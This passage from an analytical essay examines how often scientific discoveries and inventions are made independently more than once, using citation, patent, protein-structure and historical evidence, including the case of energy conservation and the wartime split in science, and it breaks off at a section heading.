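Bikard (2020) used citations to identify simultaneous discoveries. When two teams share credit for a discovery, later authors tend to cite their papers side by side in the same brackets. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for papers regularly cited this way and found 10,927 pairs. Many had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard explains that the method depends on how scientists allocate credit. So it will miss a second discoverer whom later authors ignore. He also gives each pair four measures of similarity and lets other researchers decide how similar two papers must be to count as twins.

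His data are much better for studying multiples than for counting them. PubMed held 29.3 million papers, which gives about 0.04 pairs per hundred papers, but most of those papers could never have qualified. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full text. Nobody has reported how many papers met these conditions. If one in ten did, there would be about 0.4 pairs per hundred eligible papers, rising to 3.7 if one in a hundred did. In the second case, Clancy's own numbers put the rate slightly above 3%, although he says it would be well below that.

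### Estimates from patents

Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if someone else had applied first. When two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012, allowing about two years for a decision. Even if every interference involved independent inventions, the rate of simultaneous invention would be only 0.02%.

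The 0.02% counts only disputes that reached a decision, and many cases of independent invention would never have got that far. An interference required two parties to apply for patents on the same claims at about the same time. An inventor who heard of a rival's patent had little reason to apply, and scientists can publish a second paper on a result far more easily than inventors can patent a second copy of a machine. I would therefore not read the figure as evidence that inventors repeat each other a hundred times less often than scientists do.

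Clancy's other patent estimate covers a longer period. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Over the following decade, examiners used about 14% of them to reject a later application for lack of novelty. Many of those later applicants had claimed too much and could narrow their claims. To allow for this, Clancy used data from Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in which examiners rejected 56% of applications for lack of novelty at some stage and 32% of all applications never became patents. If lack of novelty had caused all of those failures, it would have permanently blocked 32/56, or 57%, of the applications rejected for it. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives an estimate that 8% of patents are reinvented within ten years.

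Clancy hesitates to put much weight on this number. Some rejected applicants were probably imitators who hoped the examiner wouldn't notice, and these should not count. But the data also leave out inventors who search the records, find an earlier patent and give up. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that when the patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, overlap between new applications and pending ones fell by 5–15%. Most of the overlap therefore did not depend on the *disclosure delay*, the time between making a discovery and others learning of it. Applicants could have found the earlier work but had not looked, or had looked and applied anyway.

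### From a yearly chance to a twenty-year wait

A low rate of simultaneous discovery does not mean that an idea would have been lost without its discoverer, because someone could have found it later. Clancy converts one into the other. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea in any given year is $p$, and $p$ never changes, the chance that nobody has published it after $n$ years is

$$(1-p)^n$$

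If an idea has a 3% chance each year of being found by someone else, the chance that no one else finds it in twenty years is $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. With a 10% yearly chance, this falls to $0.90^{20} \approx 0.12$, so about seven in eight such ideas would have another discoverer within that time.

The result depends heavily on what the measured rates refer to. Hagstrom's 2.5% is a risk per project, and Clancy's calculation treats a project as taking one year. If projects take two years, a 3% risk per project gives about a 74% chance that the idea is still undiscovered after twenty years. That chance would be 98% if the yearly risk were 0.1%, which is closer to the figure from patent interferences.

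Clancy notes that the yearly chance of discovery may change over time. It could rise as neighbouring results make the idea easier to see, or fall as researchers move on to other topics. He also notes that some ideas are more likely to be found than others, which affects the calculation. Suppose nine ideas in ten have a yearly chance of 1% and the tenth has a chance of 21%. The average is still 3%, but about 74% of the ideas would remain unfound after twenty years, compared with 54% if every idea had the average chance. Nearly all the unfound ideas would be ones with a 1% chance.

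The rates also all come from a world in which the first discoverer was at work. A scientist who knows that a strong laboratory is close to solving a problem may choose a different one, but might have taken up the first problem if the laboratory had not existed. This is Merton's forestalled multiple at an earlier stage, before the rival has done any work. Clancy's method could therefore underestimate how quickly someone would replace a missing discoverer, though nobody has measured by how much.

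### Potter's count of major inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, found a far higher rate in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by starting with important inventions. He took the inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, about 190, and looked for other people who had worked on each one. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 (55%), and multiple successes or near-successes for 72 (38%).

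The difference between 105 and 72 matters because the larger number includes people who never made the invention. Potter counted earlier descriptions of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For instance, Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on something like a transistor in 1926, but he probably never built one, and the materials of the time would almost certainly have made it impossible. Potter also counted serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's work on making ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did successfully. These cases are good evidence that an idea was available to more than one person, but not that two people made the same invention. So 38% is the figure to compare with the other repeat rates, though it still includes some near-misses.

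Potter tried to exclude copies. He did not count Thomas Hancock as a second inventor of vulcanised rubber, because Hancock apparently developed his process only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In less clear cases, Potter generally accepted published accounts that described two efforts as independent, and he did not exclude people merely because they might have known about other attempts. He acknowledged making many judgement calls, such as whether to count Gray's telephone as a description or a serious attempt.

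The dates in his list also affect the result. According to Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, which reuses a list of 190 major inventions, the dates mostly refer to the first version of an invention rather than the first practical one. The ballpoint pen appears under 1888, though practical ballpoints came in the 1930s. When an invention's name covers everything from a crude prototype to a product, a second person can more easily be counted as its inventor.

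The estimates also allow very different amounts of time for a second discovery:

| Estimate | Unit | Time allowed for the second discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Research projects | Until the project ends | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures | Until the first structure becomes public | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | New technical terms | The same year | At most 5.6% |
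| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | US patents | While the claims are in dispute | 0.02% |
| Clancy, from rejected applications | US patents | About ten years | Roughly 8% |
| Potter | Major inventions | No limit | 38% |

A longer period produces more repeats. At 3% a year, about 46% of ideas would have a second discoverer within twenty years, which is more than Potter found with no time limit. His count therefore conflicts less with the low rates than it appears to. But the comparison is rough, because people usually stop looking for an invention once it is public.

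Potter found no clear change in the frequency of multiple efforts between 1800 and 1970, although multiple successes may have become less common in the twentieth century. He also found little difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions. With 190 inventions spread over 17 decades, only a large difference would have been visible.

### The disruption index and its dispute

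Two studies published in 2025 tried to find multiples in citation data on a much larger scale. Both concern the disruption index, a measure of whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. The index sorts later papers into those that cite the paper but none of its references ($N_i$), those that cite both ($N_j$), and those that cite only its references ($N_k$):

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

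If 100 later papers cite only the new paper and 100 cite only its references, $D$ is 0.5. If every paper that cites the new paper also cites at least one of its references, $D$ is negative. High values are supposed to identify breakthroughs that made earlier work obsolete.

Li and colleagues argue that a paper with a high $D$ mainly displaces its most-cited reference, so they treat high-$D$ papers with the same most-cited reference as a multiple. They grouped 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 this way, all with at least 100 citations and $D$ above 0.2. A few references had many displacing papers while most had few, a long-tailed pattern that contradicts the Poisson model of chance repeats. They found the same pattern in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in the Protein Data Bank, and concluded that breakthroughs come as multiples and are therefore inevitable.

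This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. The shape of the distribution shows how multiples vary in size, not how many discoveries are singletons, and Merton and Simonton deliberately collected no singletons. It is also doubtful that the papers in each group report the same discovery. To support their grouping, they show that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, so two papers in the same field can easily have nothing else in common.

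Their best examples are not all clearly independent either. They rightly pair Alonzo Church with Alan Turing, who both reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal systems. They also pair Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling with James Watson and Francis Crick, since all four rejected Linus Pauling's triple-helix model of DNA. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their own model. Citation counts can't reveal this, and the method includes no other test of independence.

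Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that the index fails on simultaneous discoveries in particular. Suppose two teams make the same discovery and 100 later papers cite both. If neither team cites the other, those papers belong to $N_i$ for each team. If one team adds a courtesy citation to the other, all 100 papers move from $N_i$ to $N_j$ for the citing team. In the earlier example, that single citation would lower $D$ from 0.5 to −0.5.

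This happened to the discovery of the J/ψ meson, which teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting both announced in November 1974. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue and cited each other. The papers score −0.11 and −0.64, near the bottom of the distribution. Kim and colleagues calculate that they would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without those citations. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass drops from 0.28 to −0.27 because he cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the idea independently. Englert and Brout did not cite Higgs, and their paper scores 0.15.

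By these figures, all four papers would fall below Li and colleagues' cut-off of 0.2, so their method would miss two of the clearest multiples in modern physics. The databases differ, so the scores might differ somewhat too. Still, the method is a poor way to count multiples, because it misses them whenever the discoverers acknowledge each other.

As an alternative, Kim and colleagues use the wider citation network to give each paper two positions in an abstract space, one near the research it drew on and the other near the research that later drew on it. The further apart the two positions are, the more disruptive the paper. Two papers that report the same discovery should have second positions that are close together, because later researchers use them in the same way.

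Kim and colleagues applied this method to the journals of the American Physical Society and found 18,417 pairs of papers from the same year that were each other's closest matches. They then checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. In 34 of them, the authors acknowledged an independent discovery of the same thing. In another 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. The remaining 16 were neither. Kim and colleagues count both of the first two groups as simultaneous discoveries, which make up 80% of the papers. The definition of a multiple used here requires independent discovery, so only the 34 qualify, a success rate of about 43%.

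Multiplying 18,417 by 43% would not give a reliable count of multiples in physics. The 80 papers are among the most cited in the journals, and multiples are probably most common among such papers. The method may also work less well on papers with few citations. It does, however, provide a long list of candidates from a known population. Checking a random sample of a few hundred pairs, including obscure ones, and searching for multiples the method missed could produce a proper repeat rate.

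### Why important problems repeat more often

The simplest explanation for the gap between 3% and 38% is that more people work on important problems. Suppose each rival has a 1% chance of solving a problem in a given year. With three rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 3%. With ten, which is not many for a problem that everyone in a field wants to solve, it is almost 10%. Over twenty years, these chances rise to about 45% and 87%.

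The best evidence again comes from structural biology. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. More teams worked on the structures with higher predictions. The most popular group of related proteins had nearly 50 times as many deposits as the median group. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17. The race itself could have drawn those extra citations, but it couldn't have affected the predictions, which used only earlier information.

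Other data also suggest that important discoveries are more likely to be duplicated. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even after he allowed for the number of papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that patent examiners used valuable patents to reject later applications more often than they used less valuable ones. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of science and technology has plenty of redundancy but its smaller branches do not.

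How often a discovery is repeated depends on how many people are able to make it, as well as on its importance. Whitty gives an example from graph theory. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson published a conjecture about colouring the edges of certain graphs, and Fisk made the same conjecture independently at the same time. Anyone at the front of the field could have thought of it. A student of a leading expert in a difficult new technique finally proved it in 1998, and the proof was long and partly done by computer. Whitty thinks the chance of a second proof that year was remote. The proof was very probably a singleton, even though the conjecture was a multiple, because far fewer people had the tools to prove the conjecture than to propose it.

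The other reason major inventions have a high measured repeat rate is that people have studied them more carefully. Historians search archives for forgotten inventors of the light bulb, and companies pay lawyers to find them when a patent is worth millions. Almost nobody does this for a minor improvement to a valve. Suppose 20% of both famous and obscure inventions have a second inventor, and historians find 90% of the second inventors for famous inventions but only 10% for obscure ones. The measured repeat rates would be 18% and 2%, even though the true rates are equal. Potter acknowledges this difficulty, since less important inventions mostly don't get written about.

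The difference is therefore probably real, but fame exaggerates it. The protein data, which don't depend on historians, show that important problems attract more people in at least one field. They don't show how much of Potter's 38% comes from this and how much comes from better documentation.

Clancy worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people will be looking for them. Mendel's work, which nobody repeated for over thirty years, is a good example. Potter is less worried, because his list includes such ideas, electrical induction among them, and still has a high repeat rate. He admits that this is only weak evidence until somebody compares the rate for inventions people knew they wanted with the rate for those they came to value later. That would require deciding, for each of 190 inventions, whether people wanted it before it existed.

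## Other explanations for repeated discovery

Even a high rate of repeated discovery would not show that shared prerequisites cause it. Two people may make the same discovery by luck, through undetected communication, or because an urgent need drew them both to the same problem. They may also have made different discoveries that historians group under one name. Several of these explanations can apply to a single case, and none depends on a chain of prerequisites.

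### Chance

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree and scientists to blindfolded pickers. Suppose 1,000 people each reach up and grasp one of 1,000 apples at random. Some apples will have one hand on them, some will have several and some will have none. People will often grasp the same apple even though no apple is riper than the rest and nobody knows what the others are doing.

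The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events, gives the expected numbers. If each apple attracts $\mu$ hands on average, the chance that a given apple attracts exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $k!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$ (with $0! = 1$). With as many pickers as apples, $\mu$ is 1. About 37% of the apples then have no hand on them, 37% have one and 26% have more than one. Price set these predictions beside Merton's list of multiples, sorted by the number of discoverers:

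| Number of discoverers | Predicted for 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not collected |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | Fewer than 1 | At least 8 |

The predictions are close for two, three and four discoverers but far off in the bottom row. Luck alone could therefore produce much of a list like Merton's. But Price could choose both the number of apples and the number of pickers, which makes a rough match easy to get.

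Simonton also fitted a Poisson distribution to 579 multiples and found a mean of about 0.8. At that mean, 45% of possible discoveries are never made, 36% are made once and 19% more than once. He thought this counted against inevitability for two reasons. This distribution describes many attempts that each have a small chance of success, whereas an inevitable discovery ought to be easy for anyone who tries. Also, if nearly half of all possible discoveries never happen, discoveries in general can't be inevitable.

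The first reason fails because one scientist's odds of solving a problem are not the odds that anyone will solve it. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance, the chance that all of them fail is about one in 23,000. The second reason depends on the number of discoveries nobody has made, which can't be observed. Simonton used the formula to estimate it from data on discoveries made at least twice. Suppose the tree has another 2,000 apples on branches that no one can reach. The multiples would look the same, but 79% of the apples would go unpicked instead of 37%. Or suppose the pickers return every season for whatever is left. Each season's multiples could still follow the formula, yet hardly any apples would remain in the end. Simonton later simulated several versions of the process, which produced matching distributions of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes.

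In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner replied to Simonton that scientists hear about each other's results and stop working on solved problems, so one discovery makes a second less likely. They preferred a version of the model that includes this effect, and argued that as communication improved over the centuries, multiples came to involve fewer people and shorter gaps. If they are right, Simonton's mean underestimates how often people would have made each discovery without news of the first, which further weakens his case against inevitability.

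Their model is also incomplete. If news of a discovery stops rivals, cases with six or more discoverers should be even rarer than Price predicted, but they are more common than that in the record. Li and colleagues found the same excess, a long tail, in citation data and in the older lists.

A long tail shows that some discoveries were more likely than others, but it doesn't rule out chance. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 apples attract half a hand each on average, and the other 100, which hang lower, attract 5.5 each. The overall mean is still one, and everyone picks blindly. About 47 apples would have six or more hands on them, compared with fewer than one on Price's tree, and about 55% of all the apples would have none.

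The repeat rates in scientific papers also suggest unequal odds. If every discovery had the same odds, a repeat rate of 3% would mean that each was made about 0.06 times on average, with roughly one triple for every fifty doubles. Merton's list has more than one triple for every four doubles. His list over-represents famous cases, but the long tail also appears in the protein data, which were not selected for fame.

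A long tail in the distribution of repeated discoveries would also appear if scientists crowded into fashionable subjects and ignored the rest, so it only weakly supports Li and colleagues' inference that discoveries are inevitable. The data are consistent with chance if some discoveries were more likely than others, but why their odds differed still needs to be explained.

### Demand and attention

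A discovery is more likely when more people are looking for it. Merton made attention to a problem a condition of inevitability, and wrote that social needs, developments within a science, or both can focus researchers on it. He also thought multiples showed that scientists far apart were responding to much the same social and intellectual forces, so that a "Robinson Crusoe of science" was a figment. But these forces include both the knowledge scientists share and the problems they care about, and we can't tell from a multiple alone which mattered more.

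If attention is the main cause of repeated discovery, several people should make the same discovery after a new need arises, even when the components are old, and this should be rare in subjects that few people care about. The telephone fits the first prediction, since its physics had been available for 45 years when telegraph companies began paying for related work. Clancy found that repeats are relatively common for ideas people know will be important and less common for other ideas, which fits the second prediction.

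Brooke, in the London Review of Books, mentions a social explanation for why Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Both came from Britain, which was full of industrial competition, both remembered Malthus at a critical moment, and an anonymous book of 1844, *Vestiges*, had already made evolution a topic of public discussion. This may explain why two Englishmen thought of competition, but not why it was these two, since many of their countrymen lived with the same factories and could have read the same books. Darwin and Wallace stood apart because they had collected animals and plants on distant islands and were trying to explain where species came from. The social explanation also doesn't cover Hutton, who had arrived at natural selection without either Malthus or *Vestiges*.

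Attention is hard to separate from prerequisites because a new result often supplies both. Ørsted's result of 1820 made further discoveries possible and also made electromagnetism exciting. Within about a year, Faraday had made a wire carrying a current rotate around a magnet (Bowler and Morus, 2020, *The Conservation of Energy*). In France, André-Marie Ampère showed that a coil carrying a current behaves like a magnet. Both explanations predict a burst of work straight after a new result. Their predictions differ when the result and the interest in the subject arise at different times.

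### Communication

People who work on the same problems are often in personal contact. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, tried to measure the two factors separately. They studied 3GPP, the consortium that develops technical standards for mobile phones, because it publishes its documents, minutes and meeting attendance lists. Companies also patent nearly everything they invent for these standards, since a patent that every phone maker needs is very valuable. The data covered 77 meetings of a working group on radio technology between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms.

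Kang and Bekkers compared pairs of patents from different firms. If both firms had filed after the same meeting, they had seen the same information about the problems to be solved. If the inventors had also attended that meeting, they could have talked. In simplified form, the model was

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 M + \text{controls}$$

where $Y$ records whether the two inventions are similar, $C$ is 1 if the firms had the same information, and $M$ is 1 if the inventors attended the same meeting. The coefficient $\beta_2$ therefore measures what meeting adds to shared information. Both effects were positive, and meeting had the larger one. It raised the likelihood of similar inventions up to about fivefold, to as much as 2.3 percentage points. Kang and Bekkers also found both effects in a second analysis, which used patent office records to identify identical inventions.

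The result is good evidence that people in contact produce similar inventions, but it probably overstates how much of the similarity the contact caused. Firms are likely to send engineers who already work on whatever the meeting will discuss. The effect of shared information is also uncertain because the group met about every two months, so patents that followed the same meeting were filed at about the same time, when much of the industry may have had the same concerns anyway. The controls for calendar year are too coarse to rule this out.

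Contact between discoverers is a common problem in the historical cases too. In 1874 Joseph Achille Le Bel and Jacobus van 't Hoff each proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point towards the corners of a tetrahedron. Brooke notes that a philosopher of science used this case to argue that accumulated data are enough to produce a discovery. But Le Bel and van 't Hoff had both worked in Adolphe Wurtz's laboratory in Paris that year. There is no good evidence that either took the idea from the other, and they argued for it in different ways. Still, they shared a laboratory as well as data, so the case can't show that the data alone were enough.

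Communication can also prevent multiples, depending on what people pass on. Researchers who learn that a rival has finished a result have reason to stop working on it, which is the effect Brannigan and Wanner emphasised. But hearing about a promising problem, or a rumour that somebody is close to solving it, encourages them to start. Better journals could therefore make multiples rarer while meetings make them more common.

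Hidden communication can't explain every case. Seki and Bernoulli published the same sequence of numbers a year apart in Japan and Switzerland, and there is no known way either could have learned of the other's work. Where contact was possible, the best evidence of copying is a shared arbitrary detail, such as an unusual symbol or a mistake, because people working independently have no particular reason to share it. Matching correct answers are weaker evidence, since two people who solve the same equation correctly should get the same answer without copying.

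### Different discoveries under one name

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that the Ogburn–Thomas list mixes up kinds of invention with individual inventions. The steamboat is a kind of invention, and its five claimants could have built boats with different engines and means of propulsion. In that case, they shared a goal but did not make the same invention. A shared goal is better evidence of shared demand than of shared prerequisites.

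In 1978, the historian of technology Edward Constant examined two kinds of machine, steam turbines and Pelton water wheels, and stressed how much the supposed duplicates differed. Charles Parsons wanted to drive electric generators, and he let steam expand in many small stages through successive rings of blades. Gustaf de Laval, who had been working on machines that separate cream from milk, aimed jets of steam at a single wheel that spun extremely fast. Both machines are steam turbines, but nobody could have built one from a description of the other.

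Ideas are even easier to lump together, because a modern reader can find a famous theory in a passage whose author gave it little importance. In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed crediting people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work. He applied this rule to John Maynard Keynes's theory of what determines a country's output and employment, which other scholars had also credited to the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and to a group of Swedish economists. Patinkin argued that the theory was not the central message of Kalecki's work or the Swedish group's, and that Keynes's discovery was therefore not a multiple discovery.

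Patinkin's rule would also exclude Patrick Matthew, whose central message in 1831 was about timber for ships. That is sensible if we want to know whether biology would have arrived at natural selection without Darwin and Wallace, because a few passages that hardly anyone notices don't change a science. But Matthew should count if we want to know whether the idea could have been conceived by 1831, since he described it briefly in an appendix that year.

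If the standard for sameness is strict enough, no discoveries count as multiples, since no two people write quite the same thing. For an argument about prerequisite chains, a reasonable compromise is to count two results as the same if later researchers could have built on either. Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus pass this test because mathematicians can translate between them.

### Energy conservation

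The principle of energy conservation states that energy can change form but the total in an isolated system stays the same. In 1959 the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn presented it as a multiple discovery by twelve "pioneers". *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (Kipnis, 2014) dates their work to between 1830 and 1850. Bowler and Morus give a wider span, from the mid-1820s to the mid-1850s, so "simultaneous" here means within about thirty years.

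Kuhn divided the twelve into three groups, according to Katzir's *Employment Before Formulation* (2019). Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz combined a general principle with quantitative applications. Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave-Adolphe Hirn dealt only with the exchange of heat and mechanical work. Karl Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus Liebig had general ideas about the forces of nature but no quantitative concept of energy.

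Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz all reached the principle of energy conservation in the 1840s, though they came from different backgrounds. According to *Scientific and Technical Understanding of Energy*, Mayer was a physician on a Dutch ship, Joule a brewer turned physicist, Colding an engineer and Helmholtz a surgeon in the Prussian army. If the state of physics was all they had in common, it would be a plausible explanation for their shared discovery.

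Kuhn offered three reasons for the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation. Scientists had found many new ways to turn one natural force into another, they were interested in the efficiency of engines, and some of them, influenced by the German philosophical movement *Naturphilosophie*, believed that a single indestructible force underlay all the others. The first reason is close to a prerequisite, the second is about demand, and the third is a belief the pioneers could have picked up from the same books and teachers.

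Katzir recounts that later historians rejected two of the three factors. P. M. Heimann showed that physicists already knew of many conversions between forces in the late eighteenth century, so this knowledge does not explain the timing of the discovery. On closer study, historians also found no important contributor with a connection to *Naturphilosophie*. The concern with engines has held up better, though it mattered a great deal to Joule and apparently not at all to Helmholtz.

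Historians also questioned whether the twelve had discovered the same thing. Carnot's 1824 book gives the clearest reason for doubt. He thought heat was a fluid that does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water does work by falling through a mill. He also thought that none of the heat disappears, so if 100 units enter an engine, 100 units must come out at the lower temperature, however much work the engine does. Energy conservation implies that if the engine does work equivalent to 10 of those units, only 90 can come out. Carnot's published theory therefore contradicts the principle he supposedly helped to discover, although Bowler and Morus note that he changed his mind in manuscripts he never published.

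Joule began with the practical question of how much work his electric motors could do for each pound of zinc their batteries consumed. In 1845 he let falling weights turn a paddle wheel in a container of water and measured how much the water warmed up. He concluded that heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as an 890-pound weight does by falling one foot.

Grove, by contrast, gave lecture demonstrations. In one, light falling on a photographic plate caused a chemical change, which produced an electric current, which moved a magnetic needle and warmed a metal coil. This showed that one force could lead to another, but not how much of one was equivalent to a given amount of another. In 1847, Helmholtz showed that conservation of energy followed from either of two general assumptions. One was that all natural forces act along the line between two bodies, with a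 strength that depends on the distance between them. The other was that nobody can get work out of nothing.

Kuhn knew that the twelve had different ideas, and Katzir suggests that this is why he called them pioneers rather than discoverers. Yehuda Elkana concluded that they had addressed different problems and reached different results. An English group wanted to know how efficiently one power could be converted into another, while a mostly German one was interested in how animals produce heat and in philosophical questions about conservation. Kenneth Caneva removed Colding from the list, arguing that Colding had neither the concept of energy nor the idea of its conservation. Crosbie Smith went further and treated the principle as part of a "science of energy" that William Thomson and other northern British scientists constructed afterwards.

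Smith's point about the later construction is useful, but it leaves some things unexplained. Joule and Mayer both held that heat and mechanical work exchange at a fixed rate. This claim is much more definite than "energy is conserved" and is a better candidate for a multiple discovery. Katzir criticises Kuhn for mixing the two claims.

The pioneers also shared a method, as well as the same state of physics. Since the eighteenth century, physicists had used a rule about "living force", the mass of a body multiplied by the square of its speed. Katzir shows that Augustin Fresnel, Ampère and others applied this and similar ideas outside mechanics from the late 1810s, and that Helmholtz knew of such arguments and built on them. A method that had circulated among scientists for decades counts in favour of prerequisites, but it also makes the pioneers less independent of each other.

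*Kuhn Revisited*, a paper presented at a history of science conference in Edinburgh in July 2026, expands Kuhn's list of pioneers of energy conservation from twelve to twenty and argues that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. Liebig's muddled criticism of vital force prompted both Mayer and Helmholtz to think about how living things produce heat and do work, and Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had realised. So far only a summary of the argument is public, and a pioneer could have known another's related work without learning the decisive idea from it. But Mayer and Helmholtz seem to have been answering the same bad argument, which is a more specific link between them than the general state of physics.

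The number of people credited with discovering energy conservation also affects how we interpret discoveries with many discoverers. If possible discoveries average one discoverer each, the chance that a given one has twelve or more is less than one in a billion, so Kuhn's full list would almost be enough to refute the equal-odds version of Price's model. Counting only the first group of four would make the case unremarkable, since about one possible discovery in fifty should have four or more discoverers. Without Colding there are three, and about one in twelve should have at least that many. Some of the excess of large multiples may therefore come from historians grouping different discoveries together. Energy conservation is still decent evidence that a fixed exchange rate between heat and work was within reach by the early 1840s, but it is poor evidence that twelve people independently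 discovered a law of nature.

### Separating possibility from timing

A discovery is possible only when its prerequisites exist. Once they do, the chance that somebody makes it in a given year depends on how many people are trying and how likely each is to succeed. If $m$ people are working on a problem and each has a chance $q$ of solving it that year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

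Before the last prerequisite arrives, $q$ is zero and the size of $m$ doesn't matter. Afterwards, attention has a large effect. If $q$ is 0.5%, four people have about a 2% chance of solving the problem between them that year, while 200 people have a 63% chance. The prerequisites are the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to produce a multiple. Several discoveries within a few years therefore show that $q$ was above zero and suggest that $m$ was large, but they don't show how long the problem had been solvable.

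Failed attempts would help show whether a discovery had lacked a prerequisite or attention. If many capable people worked on a problem for decades without success, and several solved it soon after a new instrument appeared, the instrument was probably a prerequisite or close to one. If hardly anyone tried until a government offered a prize, and several people then succeeded with old tools, the problem had lacked attention. Lists of multiples can't distinguish these cases because they record only successes. A historian would have to search notebooks and grant applications for people who tried to solve the problem and failed.

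Historians could test for hidden communication by comparing scientists who worked on the same problem with and without access to each other. Secret military research might provide examples of isolated scientists, as long as spies had not connected them. If repeated discoveries were just as common among the isolated scientists, leaks could not be the main cause. It is easier to check whether loose classification has counted different results as the same discovery. Specialists could read the original texts with the names and dates removed, and use a rule agreed beforehand to judge whether the results are the same.

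The best way to measure the role of luck is to estimate how many discoverers each problem should have and see how much the real numbers differ from the estimates. Researchers could base these estimates on the number of teams at work and each problem's predicted importance. Hill and Stein made such predictions for protein structures, using information available before anyone began. If the real numbers varied around the estimates no more than the Poisson formula allows, there would be nothing left for prerequisites or communication to explain about which solvable problems had several discoverers. Prerequisites might still explain why those problems were solvable at all.

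## Do prerequisites fix when and in what order discoveries come?

If discoveries come in a fixed order, two communities that lose contact should keep making the same discoveries in the same order. If prerequisites also fix the timing, each discovery should follow soon after its last prerequisite. Simultaneous independent discoveries test these predictions only indirectly. More direct tests come from communities separated by wars or oceans, and from inventions that appeared long after their prerequisites were in place, though other factors complicate all of these tests.

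### The First World War

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost most contact with those in Germany and the other Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured part of the break using the date stamps Harvard's librarians put on incoming journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of many international meetings, in a boycott that lasted until 1926.

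Iaria and colleagues then examined papers from 160 leading journals and calculated what share of each paper's references to recent research went to its own country, to countries on the same side and to the enemy side. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share, which they report as a decline of about 85%. That figure overstates the break because it also counts the rise in the home share. The three shares add up to roughly one, so the same estimates imply that the enemy share itself fell by a little under half. Citations to enemy papers published before the war did not drop, so scientists probably cited less of the new work because they hadn't seen it, not because they refused to cite it.

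Iaria and colleagues tested whether research itself diverged by comparing paper titles, using a method that treats words as related if they tend to appear in similar contexts. After 1914, similarity to enemy titles fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to home titles, equivalent to moving from the median to about the 32nd percentile of a normal distribution. Papers from neutral countries showed no such change. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons, hardly altered the result. Similarity began to recover in the 1920s but did not return to its prewar level until 1930.

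Both sides started with the same literature in 1914. If that literature had fixed what came next, they would have kept working on the same things, and their titles would have stayed about as similar as before. The titles diverged, which is good evidence that scientists in 1914 had several directions open to them. It doesn't show that either side would never have made the other's discoveries, because titles show only what people were working on. Once one side had made a discovery, only that side could pursue whatever depended on it, so small early differences could grow even if prerequisites were strict.

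Another result from the same study supports the idea of prerequisite chains. Before the war, American biochemists relied heavily on leading German research, while American biologists relied more on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had depended on the top 1% of enemy research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3%. Evidently a few recent results were very hard to replace. But output would have fallen whether the missing results were prerequisites or had only made the work easier.

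### Soviet and American mathematics

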